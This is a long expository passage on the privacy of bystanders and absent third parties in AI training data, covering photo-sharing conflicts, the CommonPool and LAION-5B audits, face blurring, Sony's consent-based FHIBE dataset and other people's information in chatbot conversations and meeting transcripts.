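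An easier approach is to protect everyone without identifying anyone, for example by blurring all faces or replacing all names. Nobody has to register, and the passer-by is protected even if he has never heard of AI training. But this overrides the wishes of people who would like to be included, and it works much better for pictures of streets than for news reports. It may not protect the woman in the group chat, since anyone who knows her could still recognise her from the story.

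## What research on bystanders has found

Privacy researchers studied people like the passer-by in the party photo long before image generators existed. Most of their work concerns social networks and home cameras, where people mainly worry about who will see a picture. The research includes evidence on how well uploaders look after other people's interests and several proposals for settling disagreements.

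### Interdependent privacy and related terms

*Interdependent privacy* means that one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, credit the idea to a 2013 paper by Biczók and Chia. Early studies looked at apps, location sharing and genetic data, and Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin surveyed the field in 2019. A man who sends his DNA to a testing company, for example, also reveals a good deal about his sister, even though nobody photographed or named her.

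*Bystander privacy* is a narrower term for the privacy of people whom someone else's device captures, such as the passer-by. A *multiparty privacy conflict* arises when several people have a stake in the same item and disagree about who should see it, as when the child's mother asks the guest to take down the party photo. The passer-by doesn't know about the photo, so he has no conflict with anyone, and studies of conflicts miss people like him.

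*unFriendly* (Thomas, Grier and Nicol, 2010) gave an early formal definition of a conflict over who can see a post. Let *P* be the set of people the uploader allows to see the post, and let *V*₁ to *V*ₙ be the audiences that each of the *n* people mentioned in it would accept. A conflict exists if *P* ⊄ *V*₁ ∩ … ∩ *V*ₙ, meaning that at least one permitted viewer is unacceptable to at least one person mentioned.

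Using more than 80,000 Facebook profiles, they also showed that small details left visible by a person's friends can be combined to predict traits such as gender and political views, with an accuracy of up to 84%. Some users protect themselves by writing in code. Such and Criado, in *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media*, describe a 2011 study by boyd and Marwick in which a girl worded a Facebook post so that only her close friends would understand it. She can do this with her own posts, but not with a photo that a friend uploads.

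### How often people object

The most detailed figures on objections come from *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 1,033 people in the United States recruited on Amazon's crowdwork site. The survey asked 496 uploaders about the last photo they had posted that caused a conflict, and 537 other people about the last such photo that someone else had posted of them.

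In the previous two months, 53% of the people shown in others' photos had been unhappy with such a photo at least once, but only 39% of the uploaders thought they had made anyone unhappy. Happy experiences were more common, and 42% of the people shown had been pleased with such a photo five times or more.

Only 4% of the people shown said the uploader had asked for their opinion or permission, and 90% of the uploaders said they had asked nobody. These figures cover only photos that led to a conflict, so they probably understate how often uploaders ask. An uploader who asked, was refused and dropped the photo would not have had a conflict to report.

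For the same reason, the survey can't show how often uploaders predict objections correctly, since it left out the cases in which they guessed right. Some uploaders had thought about the others before posting and still did not foresee the complaint. Such and Criado give an example of how a well-meaning guess can fail. A friend publicly congratulated a man on his place in a master's programme, without knowing that he had not yet told his employer, who was also among his online contacts.

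Just over half of the people shown in the photos never complained, most often because they did not want to upset anyone. They considered 64% of these conflicts unresolved, while people who did complain considered 26% unresolved. But uploaders thought 86% of their conflicts had been resolved. So an uploader who has heard no complaint has little reason to assume that everyone in the photo is content.

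People rarely compromised. In about three quarters of the cases, the uploader removed the photo or nobody did anything. Removing the photo resolved all 338 conflicts in which uploaders did so, but about 70% of the conflicts in which nobody acted stayed unresolved. Only ten cases ended with someone cropped out of the picture, and one with a blurred face. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites more encouraging results from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on privacy around smart devices. Participants reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in just over three minutes, though it is easier to agree about a scenario than about an embarrassing photo of oneself.

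Family, friends and partners made up about 91% of the relationships between the people in the disputed photos, so the survey provides almost no evidence about strangers. Niu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone's Privacy Matters!*, examined how uploaders treat strangers. They collected 27,800 photos with the faces of ordinary people, posted by 3,036 Twitter users, and their software classed 29,840 of the 83,782 faces as bystanders. Uploaders had left 99.64% of these bystanders unmasked, though many of the bystanders may not have minded. Uploaders had edited 363 photos to protect someone's privacy, but in 106 of these they had masked friends and left bystanders recognisable.

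### Doorbells and camera glasses

Home cameras record neighbours, visitors and people in the street. Liu, Acs and Biczók read the privacy policies of 20 doorbell and camera brands. Eleven policies clearly acknowledged that the devices record people other than the owner, five did so partly, and four did not. None gave bystanders a full set of ways to learn about a recording and object to it. Eight offered some of these and twelve offered none. All 20 gave the owner control over the recordings.

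Many of the policies make the owner responsible for bystanders. Google Nest tells owners in its policy that they may need to put up a notice or get visitors' consent. ADT's policy has a broader clause for customers who provide information about someone else: "you represent that you have the authority to do so". The clause may help ADT blame the customer later, but it doesn't give the customer any authority over the other person's data.

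Camera glasses make recording harder to notice, since the wearer does not have to raise a phone. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China about six imagined scenes. On a seven-point scale, bystanders' privacy concern averaged 5.07, while wearers' concern about bystanders averaged 4.59. The gap was widest at a private party with friends. Bystanders also wanted more say over sharing and more requests for prior consent than wearers were willing to offer. Only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought the small recording light was enough.

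Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording, most often avoid the camera. They may well do less in practice, since many people in the photo survey had a real grievance but kept quiet. The gap between bystanders and wearers could also partly reflect who took part. Wang and colleagues recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups, and fewer than a quarter of the people counted as wearers had ever used such glasses. According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), an earlier study of wearers relied on their own accounts of how bystanders reacted, so its evidence about bystanders was secondhand.

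In a second study, Wang and colleagues asked ten pairs of researchers and experienced users to rate twelve protections. Each type had a drawback. For example, a sound that announces a recording disturbs the conversation, and a gesture for refusing leaves the work to the bystander.

### Rules for deciding together

Suppose the guest wants to make her party photo public, the child's mother objects, and the passer-by would agree if asked. The table shows how the main rules that Such and Criado review would apply.

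| Rule | Result for the party photo | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader decides | Public | The mother has no say |
| Anyone shown may veto | Not posted | One refusal prevails, however slight the reason |
| Majority | Public, by two votes to one | Two people with little at stake outvote the mother |
| Weighting by sensitivity | Probably not posted, because it shows a child | Software has to guess what is sensitive for whom |
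| Each person decides about their own face | Public, with the child's face blurred | The photo is spoiled, and people may still recognise the child |

Such and Criado reviewed the large social networks in 2017 and found that the uploader decided for the other people involved. That rule would work well if uploaders could predict objections, or if people who objected spoke up.

Thomas and colleagues favoured a veto for everyone involved and built Facebook prototypes that showed information only to viewers whom all of them accepted. They pointed out that the permitted audience shrinks towards nobody as a post mentions more people, unless those people have friends in common. A veto over AI training, which is a yes-or-no decision, would have the same problem. If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, a photo of two people could be used about 90% of the time, but a photo of 20 people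 only about 36%.

A veto also needs a rule for people who do not respond. If silence counts as agreement, the veto is useless to the passer-by, because he does not know about the photo. If silence counts as refusal, hardly anyone could post a street scene.

A majority vote avoids the deadlock but treats a mild wish and a serious fear alike. Weighting by sensitivity is meant to correct this. A method that Such and Criado proposed in 2016 is as strict as a veto for very sensitive items but more permissive if one person cares a lot about sharing and the others hardly mind, which resembles the way friends bargain. *Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online*, an experiment with 279 participants, gives this approach some support, since it found that people share common expectations about the privacy of online photos. But these expectations are a poor guide to unusual cases. Software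 that relied on them would rate a picture of a man walking past a café as harmless even if he were hiding from a violent former partner.

Letting people decide about their own faces removes most of the disagreement, but blurring protects them less than it seems to. Niu and colleagues chose nine people whose faces uploaders had partly masked in some photos but not in others, and could identify all nine in the masked photos from their clothes and surroundings.

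### Consent assemblies

All of these rules except the uploader's own decision require someone to find the people in the photo and ask them. To avoid this, Kyi and colleagues propose a *consent assembly*, a randomly chosen panel that decides on behalf of everyone affected by a use of data. They modelled it on citizens' assemblies, such as those that debated abortion and same-sex marriage in Ireland.

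A regulator or company would ask a consent assembly to decide whether data may be used for a purpose, such as training image generators. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and draw a panel of 30 to 200 from those who volunteer, balanced by age, gender and similar traits. For a consent assembly, they might also balance the panel by attitude to privacy. Its members would hear from the companies and from independent experts, discuss the proposed use, and then accept it, reject it or set conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of the members support.

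They illustrate this with an invented case in which a start-up wants to buy photos that people uploaded to several platforms. The panel includes people who never used these platforms, because others may have posted pictures of them. The panel refuses, mainly because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed to the platforms' terms. Because the case is invented, its outcome is not evidence of what a real panel would decide.

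An assembly would give people like the passer-by a voice without anyone having to identify them, which none of the other rules can do. However, a panel's approval of training would not count as his consent, just as the six friends in the group chat could not consent for their colleague. The panel's decision would be more like a law and would need the authority of one. Kyi and colleagues suggest that such a decision could eventually become a separate legal basis under the GDPR. People with unusual reasons to refuse would still need an individual right to object.

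The 75% threshold also strongly favors the default. If 60% of the members opposed training, the panel would make no recommendation, and companies could keep doing whatever the law already allowed.

### How software tells bystanders from subjects

Software can also protect bystanders without asking anyone, if it can pick them out. *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks* (Hasan, Crandall and colleagues, 2020) defines a subject as someone important to the photo's meaning, and a bystander as anyone else in it. The program it describes uses cues such as body position and facial expression to estimate whether a person was posing, whether someone else could have taken their place, and whether the photographer meant to include them. It then combines these estimates with the person's size in the photo. The program agreed with human raters 93% of the time when the raters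 were unanimous, and 80% when only two thirds of them agreed.

That program needed to see the whole body, which many social media photos do not show. The later classifier by Niu and colleagues works mainly from faces:

1. It finds every face in the photo.
2. It measures each face's size, position, angle, sharpness and contrast, partly in comparison with the largest face and the whole picture, and counts the faces.
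3. A small neural network combines these measurements with the appearance of the face and labels the person as a subject or a bystander.

The system was right 95.8% of the time on Twitter photos, compared with 82.7% for a reconstruction of Hasan and colleagues' method. On a general image collection, the system was right 93.2% of the time and the reconstruction 75.3%. In a separate test, the system's accuracy fell to about 85% for photos with more than ten subjects, because it mistook many of the subjects for bystanders.

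At these error rates, if a curator of training data ran the classifier on a billion faces with the same mix of bystanders and subjects as the Twitter photos, it would miss about 15 million bystanders and wrongly mark about 28 million subjects as bystanders.

"Right" here means that the software agreed with people who looked at the photo, and nobody asked the people in it. The two research groups also define a bystander differently. Niu and colleagues count anyone who did not actively take part in the photo, so if the child at the party runs past while the guest is aiming the camera at her, she is a bystander by their definition but a subject by Hasan and colleagues'. If she smiles at the camera, both groups would call her a subject, although neither she nor her mother agreed to the upload. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a willing subject may still object to the photo being posted.

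The research also found that bystanders differ from one another, although the classifier gives them all the same label. Some did not notice the camera, and others visibly did not want to be in the picture. Shop and restaurant staff may know that customers photograph them but be in no position to refuse.

### Recognising people in order to protect them

A bystander classifier can't detect whether a passer-by would rather stay in the picture. Tools that follow individual wishes usually have to recognise people first, which is also the problem with a registry of refusals.

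Hasan and colleagues describe earlier tools in which a bystander's phone broadcasts a description of their face so that nearby cameras can blur it. An attacker could submit someone else's face with a false preference. Badges and hand gestures avoid face matching, but they show everyone nearby that the person objects to being photographed. Such and Criado point out that social networks face a similar problem, since they may have to use face recognition to identify everyone in a photo before notifying them.

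I-Pic, one system that Hasan and colleagues describe, compares encrypted features, which limits what others learn about a face. But people still have to register, and the system works only with cameras that support it. Unlike a bystander classifier, it can't process photos that are already online.

### From social networks to AI training

The findings about uploaders apply almost unchanged to AI training, because the same uploads go into the datasets. A guest who posts a photo without asking the people in it has not asked them about training either, and if she doesn't mask their faces, crawlers collect the photo with the faces visible.

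The surveys' objection rates are much less useful because they can't show how many people would refuse AI training. People in the photo survey mostly complained about how they looked or who could see them. Someone who hates a drunken photo because an employer might find it may not care whether a model learns from it, and someone who is happy to share a family portrait publicly may strongly object to a company building a product with it.

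Rules that depend on the audience are also harder to apply to public datasets. Even on social networks, uploaders described 15% of the disputed photos as public, while the people shown described 34% that way. With a public dataset, neither group knows which developers will download the photo or what their models will do. Thomas and colleagues' *P* is therefore unknown, so nobody can check whether it fits within the audiences that the people shown would accept.

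Removal settled every conflict in which uploaders used it, but it can't delete copies that developers have already downloaded or undo a model's training. It took time even on social networks. In a 2015 study cited by Such and Criado, deleted photos stayed available at their web addresses for three days on Instagram and seven on Facebook.

Bystanders therefore have to be protected before a photo goes online. Bystander detection is well suited to this because it doesn't require anyone to complain or the platform to know who will see the photo. Niu and colleagues suggest that platforms run it on every upload, show the uploader which people it found, and ask whether to mask them. The uploader would then have to think about bystanders before posting the photo, but would still decide whether to mask them.

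## People in photographs used for training

Masking faces at upload can't help people whose photos are already online. Researchers have trained AI on such photos for well over a decade. In one of the best-known cases, the uploaders had deliberately offered the photos for reuse, but the people in them had not.

### From Flickr to face recognition

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that opened in 2004, lets its users publish pictures under Creative Commons licences. *AI_Commons* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023) describes how some of these pictures came to be used for face recognition. By 2014 the site held almost 400 million such photos. Researchers from Yahoo, Snapchat, a US national laboratory and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, put a quarter of them into a dataset called YFCC100M. Others later used 3 million of these photos to build MegaFace, which became a standard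 dataset for training and testing face recognition. In 2019 the researcher Adam Harvey drew attention to MegaFace because the people in it had never agreed to be included.

Most of the Flickr users had presumably taken their own photos, so their licences were genuine, unlike an open licence that a fan puts on someone else's drawing. But a copyright licence gives up only the photographer's claims over the picture. A man in the photo may not want software to recognise him in the street, and the photographer cannot waive that interest for him. The mismatch is especially large in face recognition, because developers want the photo for the face, which the photographer did not create.

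Respect for copyright may have made things worse for the people in the photos. According to Tarkowski and Warso, companies and research institutes relied on openly licensed works to avoid infringing copyright. As a result, they used photos of the photographers' friends and relatives. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many dataset developers still wrongly assume that a Creative Commons licence covers privacy.

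Stricter licences would not have helped the people in the photos much, because the photographer chooses the licence. Harvey also found that the makers of face datasets ignored some licence conditions, such as crediting the photographer or avoiding commercial use. Some experts told Tarkowski and Warso that ignoring these conditions might be legal, because exceptions to copyright could cover the use.

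### The CommonPool audit

The curators of LAION-5B and CommonPool did not select photos by licence. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool and found detailed evidence of who ended up in such a dataset. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest official version, a random 0.1% of the 12.8 billion entries. They used software to read the text inside the pictures and to flag names, identity numbers and other personal details. Many of the flags were wrong, so they checked them by hand and counted only what they could confirm.

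A keyword search for résumés produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a profile or news article shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168 résumés. Scaling up by 1,000 to cover the whole dataset gives 168,000, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. The often-quoted figure of at least 136,000 is the lower end of that range. The count leaves out anyone without a public profile, so the true number is probably higher.

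Some of these résumés also contain other people's details, such as referees' contact information or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Even someone who uploads their own résumé may be uploading data about other people without asking them.

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by running a face detector over the images. Their download program blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off. To test the detector, Hong and colleagues ran a commercial one, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. The researchers checked all of these and saw real human faces in 854. They estimate that, across the full dataset, the blurring misses 100 to 119 million images of real faces.

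Most of the missed faces cover fewer than 400 pixels, so it would be hard to recognise the person from the face alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaled up in the same way, that would be more than 6 million images of each kind.

The estimate covers only images in which the curators' detector found no faces. It would leave out the party photo if the detector found the child's face but missed that of the passer-by behind her. Rekognition found extra faces in roughly 1,500 images where the curators' detector had found at least one, though nobody checked these by hand. The blurring may therefore miss well over 100 million people.

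The blurring also has a side effect, because anyone can use the published face positions to cut the faces out instead.

### Children's photos in LAION-5B

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children. The organisation had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries, and does not explain how it chose them. The counts therefore show that such photos are easy to find, but not how many the dataset contains.

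Many of the children were easy to identify. One caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (3 and 4), and the name of their preschool in Perth. Information attached to a photo of a newborn girl revealed her name and the hospital where she was born.

Children or their families had posted some of the photos on blogs and sharing sites. Schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. One image came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had set it to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results. Many of the photos did not turn up in an ordinary web search, so few people had probably seen them before.

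LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the photos. It also told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, which it called the most effective protection. LAION is partly right, because removing a link from one dataset does not stop the next curator from collecting the same photo. But families do not always control the page where a photo appears. A mother can delete a photo from her own blog but can only ask a school to take one down, and the teenagers in the unlisted video may not have known it was online.

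LAION took its LAION-5B dataset offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found known images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. According to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), the new version no longer contains the photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children that the organisation had reported. Models trained on the old version did not change. Human Rights Watch also points out that it could check LAION-5B only because the dataset is public, and that outsiders cannot check companies' private datasets.

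How much the removal protects these children depends on the type of harm. LAION disputes that models trained on its data can reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel. That denial is too broad, since Hong and colleagues cite research that extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators. But a photo that appears only once in the data is unlikely to be reproduced.

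Human Rights Watch worries more about sexual deepfakes. It describes cases in Melbourne and several Brazilian states in which people took girls' photos from social media and altered them with AI. An abuser can do this to a girl who was never in the generator's training data, because the abuser supplies her picture. According to Human Rights Watch, the training data gives the generator a general ability to produce realistic images of children. Removing photos of 720 children from a dataset of billions barely affects that ability. To reduce it, a curator would have to leave out children in general, including those whose families never complained.

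### Blurring faces

Blurring faces protects people without their having to ask, and for many purposes it has little downside for developers. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.4 million photos that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people, but 17% of the photos contain a face, often because someone is sitting in the chair or holding the beer bottle that the photo is meant to show.

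The researchers blurred all the faces and then trained a range of classifiers. On average, the share of photos whose correct label was among a model's five best guesses fell by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points when a grey box covered the faces. Models trained on the blurred photos also did about as well as others when the researchers adapted them to new tasks, including one about faces.

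The main test used blurred photos for both training and evaluation, so it does not show how well the classifiers would work on unblurred photos. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained models on altered photos and tested them on unaltered ones. They used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and everyday photos from COCO. As well as blurring, they tried replacing people with computer-generated ones. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

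| Change to the training photos | Task | Unaltered photos | Altered photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces, street scenes | Outlining people | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Blurred faces, everyday photos | Locating points on the body | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Invented faces, everyday photos | Locating points on the body | 65.2 | 60.6 |
| Blurred bodies, street scenes | Outlining people | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Invented bodies, street scenes | Outlining people | 35.0 | 20.3 |

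Blurring faces barely affected model performance on street scenes, where most people are far away or looking elsewhere. It reduced performance much more on everyday photos, where people often face the camera, probably partly because the points models must locate there include the eyes and nose. A later paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026), also cites tests in which anonymisation hurt smaller models and models using high-resolution images the most.

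Image generators lose some quality too when trained on blurred photos. In *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023), the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures as a group differ from real ones, rose by 0.3 points for street scenes and by 1.8 for a more varied collection. The comparison used another team's published scores for the unblurred photos, so small differences may have other causes.

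Blurring faces most helps people in the background, whose faces are often the only thing that could identify them to a stranger. It helps much less if the caption names the person or an acquaintance would recognise their clothes. Yang and colleagues stress that blurring offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

Blurring also doesn't stop a model from learning about faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) looked for artificial neurons that respond mainly to human faces. It found 213 in models trained on the ordinary version of ImageNet and 142 in models trained on the blurred version. Some of those 142 responded more to women's faces than to men's. This doesn't threaten the passer-by, since a neuron that responds to faces in general doesn't identify him. But it means a developer can't rely on blurring to keep a model from sorting people by gender or race. CommonPool's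 curators found that models trained on their blurred images could still do this far better than chance.

The quality of the blurring depends on how much the curator is willing to spend. Yang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct the face detector's results, which reduced missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 photos in 20 categories chosen to be difficult. Nobody could afford to check billions of images this way, so CommonPool relied on software alone.

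### Leaving people out

A dataset without people protects a passer-by better than blurring their face does, because it also leaves out their clothes and surroundings. Yang and colleagues mention one such dataset, which Asano and colleagues published in 2021.

Removing photos with faces would affect some subjects much more than others. Yang and colleagues found that removing every ImageNet photo with a face would eliminate fewer than 2% of the bird photos, but 48% of those showing musical instruments and 59% of those showing clothing. The CommonPool curators' face detector flagged about a quarter of the images that Hong and colleagues sampled from that dataset, although some of these were false alarms.

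The larger loss is that the model learns nothing about people. In the street scenes, models trained on blurred bodies could hardly outline a person, and a model trained without any images of people would presumably do no better. That is harmless in software that identifies birds but dangerous in a driverless car. An image generator trained this way could not draw people, which would disappoint some users but also prevent most deepfakes.

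A curator could leave out only photographs of children, which would address Human Rights Watch's concern most directly. But software would have to estimate people's ages, and Hong and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable. The faces that CommonPool's detector missed also looked younger on average than the ones it found, so a filter built on that detector might fail children more often than adults.

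### Removal on request

Removal on request affects only the people who object, and the current number of requests is too small to noticeably affect a model's accuracy. Most of the effort falls on the person making the request. The 720 children's photos were removed because an organisation had searched for them. Another person had already done the hardest part by finding their own medical records in LAION-5B, but one of the dataset's creators still referred them to the site that hosted the images.

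People must learn that they are in the dataset before they can ask for removal. LAION's search tool was meant to help with this. Users could search with words or a picture, and the tool compared pictures by their general content. For *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023), researchers searched the LAION-5B index with portraits of celebrities.

A woman could also search with a portrait of herself, but a violent former partner could search with an old photo of her. The results might show him where she works or who her friends are. Better face recognition in the search would help both of them equally.

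An operator could require proof that the person searching is the person in the portrait. This would keep out most strangers, but, like a registry of refusals, it would require people to hand over their faces, and it would protect only the official tool. LAION's tool has gone offline, but Hong and colleagues note that anyone can still run its code on their own computer. Search therefore remains available to experts but not to most of the people in the dataset.

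Searching by uploader would reveal less. Tarkowski and Warso describe tools that let people who have licensed their photos check whether those photos are in a dataset. The guest could use such a tool to find out that her party photo is in one. The passer-by would learn of it only if she told him, and she doesn't know who he is.

A successful request also achieves less than people may expect. If a host deletes a photo, later users of CommonPool can't download it from that address. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked, but CommonPool still contained the captions for these photos, including any names. By then, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, more than 2.2 million times, so a deletion may come too late.

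### Asking and paying people first

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI tried to avoid these problems by getting everyone's consent in advance. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in November 2025, contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. They built it to test whether AI systems work equally well for different groups of people.

Every subject in a FHIBE photo had to sign a consent form, including any friend or partner pictured with the person who submitted it. The copyright holder had to sign a separate agreement. A Flickr licence had seemed to cover both permissions.

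Sony required the companies that recruited participants for its FHIBE image dataset to pay them at least the local minimum wage for their time. The median payment to the people in the photos was twelve times that. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony then checks the person's identity, releases a new version of the dataset without the photos within 30 days, and emails all users asking them to delete the old one. It can reach them because they have to register before downloading. Withdrawal does not affect software or publications that others have already produced with the photos.

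People in the background had not signed anything, so Xiang and colleagues removed them. They used a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint over these people and details such as licence plates, then checked every photo by hand. About 10% of the photos needed changes. On four tasks, including detecting faces and outlining people, existing models scored about the same on the photos before and after the changes. This method protects passers-by more completely than any other in these datasets, and it doesn't require finding them. However, it relied on a generator trained on parts of LAION-5B.

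Such care is expensive. Sony collected 28,703 photos at an average of $10.75 each and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about another $450,000, for a total of roughly $74 per published photo, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 per photo, a dataset the size of LAION-5B would cost about $63 billion. Photos without people can be much cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite GeoDE, a dataset of object photos that cost $1.08 per image.

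Researchers can't use FHIBE to test how well a model would perform if trained only on photos with consent, because its terms forbid training except to detect or reduce bias. Some indirect evidence suggests it would perform worse. On a standard measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored 70, while COCO scored 86 and another dataset of web photos scored 151. People who submit photos of themselves tend to stand in the middle of the picture, close to the camera. But two older datasets collected with consent were far less varied than FHIBE, so better collection methods can narrow the gap.

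FHIBE also excludes children. It did not fully prevent uploaders from submitting other people's photos, because participants sent in their pictures online and Sony had no reliable way to check that the sender was the person shown. Xiang and colleagues looked for matching pictures on the web and for suspicious details, such as a landmark that did not fit the stated location, and removed 3,848 photos of 1,718 people. They then searched more thoroughly for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found photos of 14 of them online. If the rate is similar for the others, several dozen more people in the dataset may have photos online, though some may have posted their own pictures.

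Xiang and colleagues suspect that their efforts to be fair encouraged some participants to send in photos of someone else. The recruiting companies offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people.

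## Other people's words and secrets in conversations

Sony could ask everyone in a photo to sign a consent form because they were all visible, but a conversation may reveal the most about someone who was absent and never named.

### Several authors, and people who took no part

*From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024) calls data *co-generated* if people or organisations other than its holder helped to produce it. Conversations fit this definition especially well because each message depends on the ones before it. For example, "Yes, since March" reveals a woman's medical treatment only when read with the question before it, "Is she having chemotherapy?", so neither writer has disclosed the whole fact alone.

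Forum threads have the same structure but involve more people. Suppose a woman asks for advice on a public forum about her brother's gambling debts. Ten strangers reply, and three of them quote her question. Readers may also vote on the replies, and developers can use those votes as preference data. The forum's operator sets the robots.txt file for all eleven authors. If the woman deletes her question, the three quotations and the advice about the debts stay online. Her brother wrote none of the thread and may not know it exists.

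Datasets also include private correspondence, such as the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the failed energy company. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe one email in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. His wife didn't work at Enron, and a dataset sorted by author would file her number under his name.

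The absent person may also be the one who wants the record kept. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes how Lindsay Waninger, an American scientist, was dismissed in a remote meeting while an AI notetaker was recording. Her colleagues kept talking after she left, and the software sent her the transcript of that part too. In it, one of them hopes that her replacement will be a "relatively strapping young man". She has sued for sex discrimination and needs the transcript as evidence, not as training data, but a rule that let only the speakers decide whether to keep it would have favoured her colleagues, even though they were discussing her job.

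### What people tell chatbots about others

A chatbot service asks only the user to accept its terms, but people often want help with situations that involve others, such as a quarrel. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that users frequently disclose sensitive information about themselves or others, for example when they ask a chatbot to draft an email.

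It is hard to say how often chatbot users disclose other people's information. Researchers have measured how much personal information chats contain, but no published count from 2025 or 2026 seems to separate the user's own information from other people's. The most detailed evidence is older and comes from WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Its curators gave people free access to the models in return for permission to share their chats. These users consented much more clearly than people whose posts a crawler collects, but only for themselves.

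*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, each from a different internet address. WildChat's curators had already run software to remove personal details, but a second detector still found some in more than 70% of the queries. Even among translation requests, about half contained them.

The 70% figure overstates the problem in one way, because the detector also flagged names of organisations, characters in stories and pieces of program code that looked like web addresses. But the detector missed secrets that contain no name or number. Nearly 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that falls outside the usual categories of personal details. Neither figure shows whose information it was.

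Much of what users shared in the conversations concerned other people. Users who wanted help with a message often pasted in private texts and emails word for word, especially ones about work and money. A lecturer asking for a recommendation letter gave a student's mark. Another user described a girlfriend's video with another boy and asked who was in the wrong.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 to label every conversation that quoted emails or messages, which would have come closest to a count of other people's words. They dropped the category after checking 20 of its positive labels by hand and finding that fewer than 70% were right. Newer models would probably do better. A count from WildChat would still be a poor guide to chatbot use in general, because free access through a research project may have attracted people with unusually sensitive or forbidden requests.

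Pasting someone's messages into a chatbot also moves them into a setting that people treat as less private. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. On average, they did not expect their chats to stay private. A user who expects this can hold back his own secrets, but a friend who texted him in confidence had no chance to do the same.

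Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) who used chatbots for emotional support often told them things that they would not tell another person. The confidentiality rules that bind licensed clinicians do not apply to these chats, and the terms of service allow companies to train on them. If a woman tells a chatbot about her mother's drinking, neither of them has the protection that a therapist's duty of confidentiality to the daughter would give them both.

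A model trained on such material can reproduce it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* describes the Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which users accused of leaking addresses and bank details from the KakaoTalk messages in its training data. KakaoTalk is a messaging app, so every exchange in that data involved at least two people.

### A meeting participant without an account

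Meeting recorders capture the words of people who have no relationship with the companies that make the recorders. Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter Notetaker, a program that transcribes meetings. Brewer had no account with its maker, Otter.ai. In August 2025 he sued the company in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone in his position.

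The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025) alleges that Otter asks the meeting host for permission to join and record only if the host has no Otter account, and that it doesn't ask the other participants, who can't turn it off. Account holders can have Otter notify participants before a meeting, but this setting is off by default. The complaint adds that a rival product, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording, so Otter's lack of such an option is not technically necessary.

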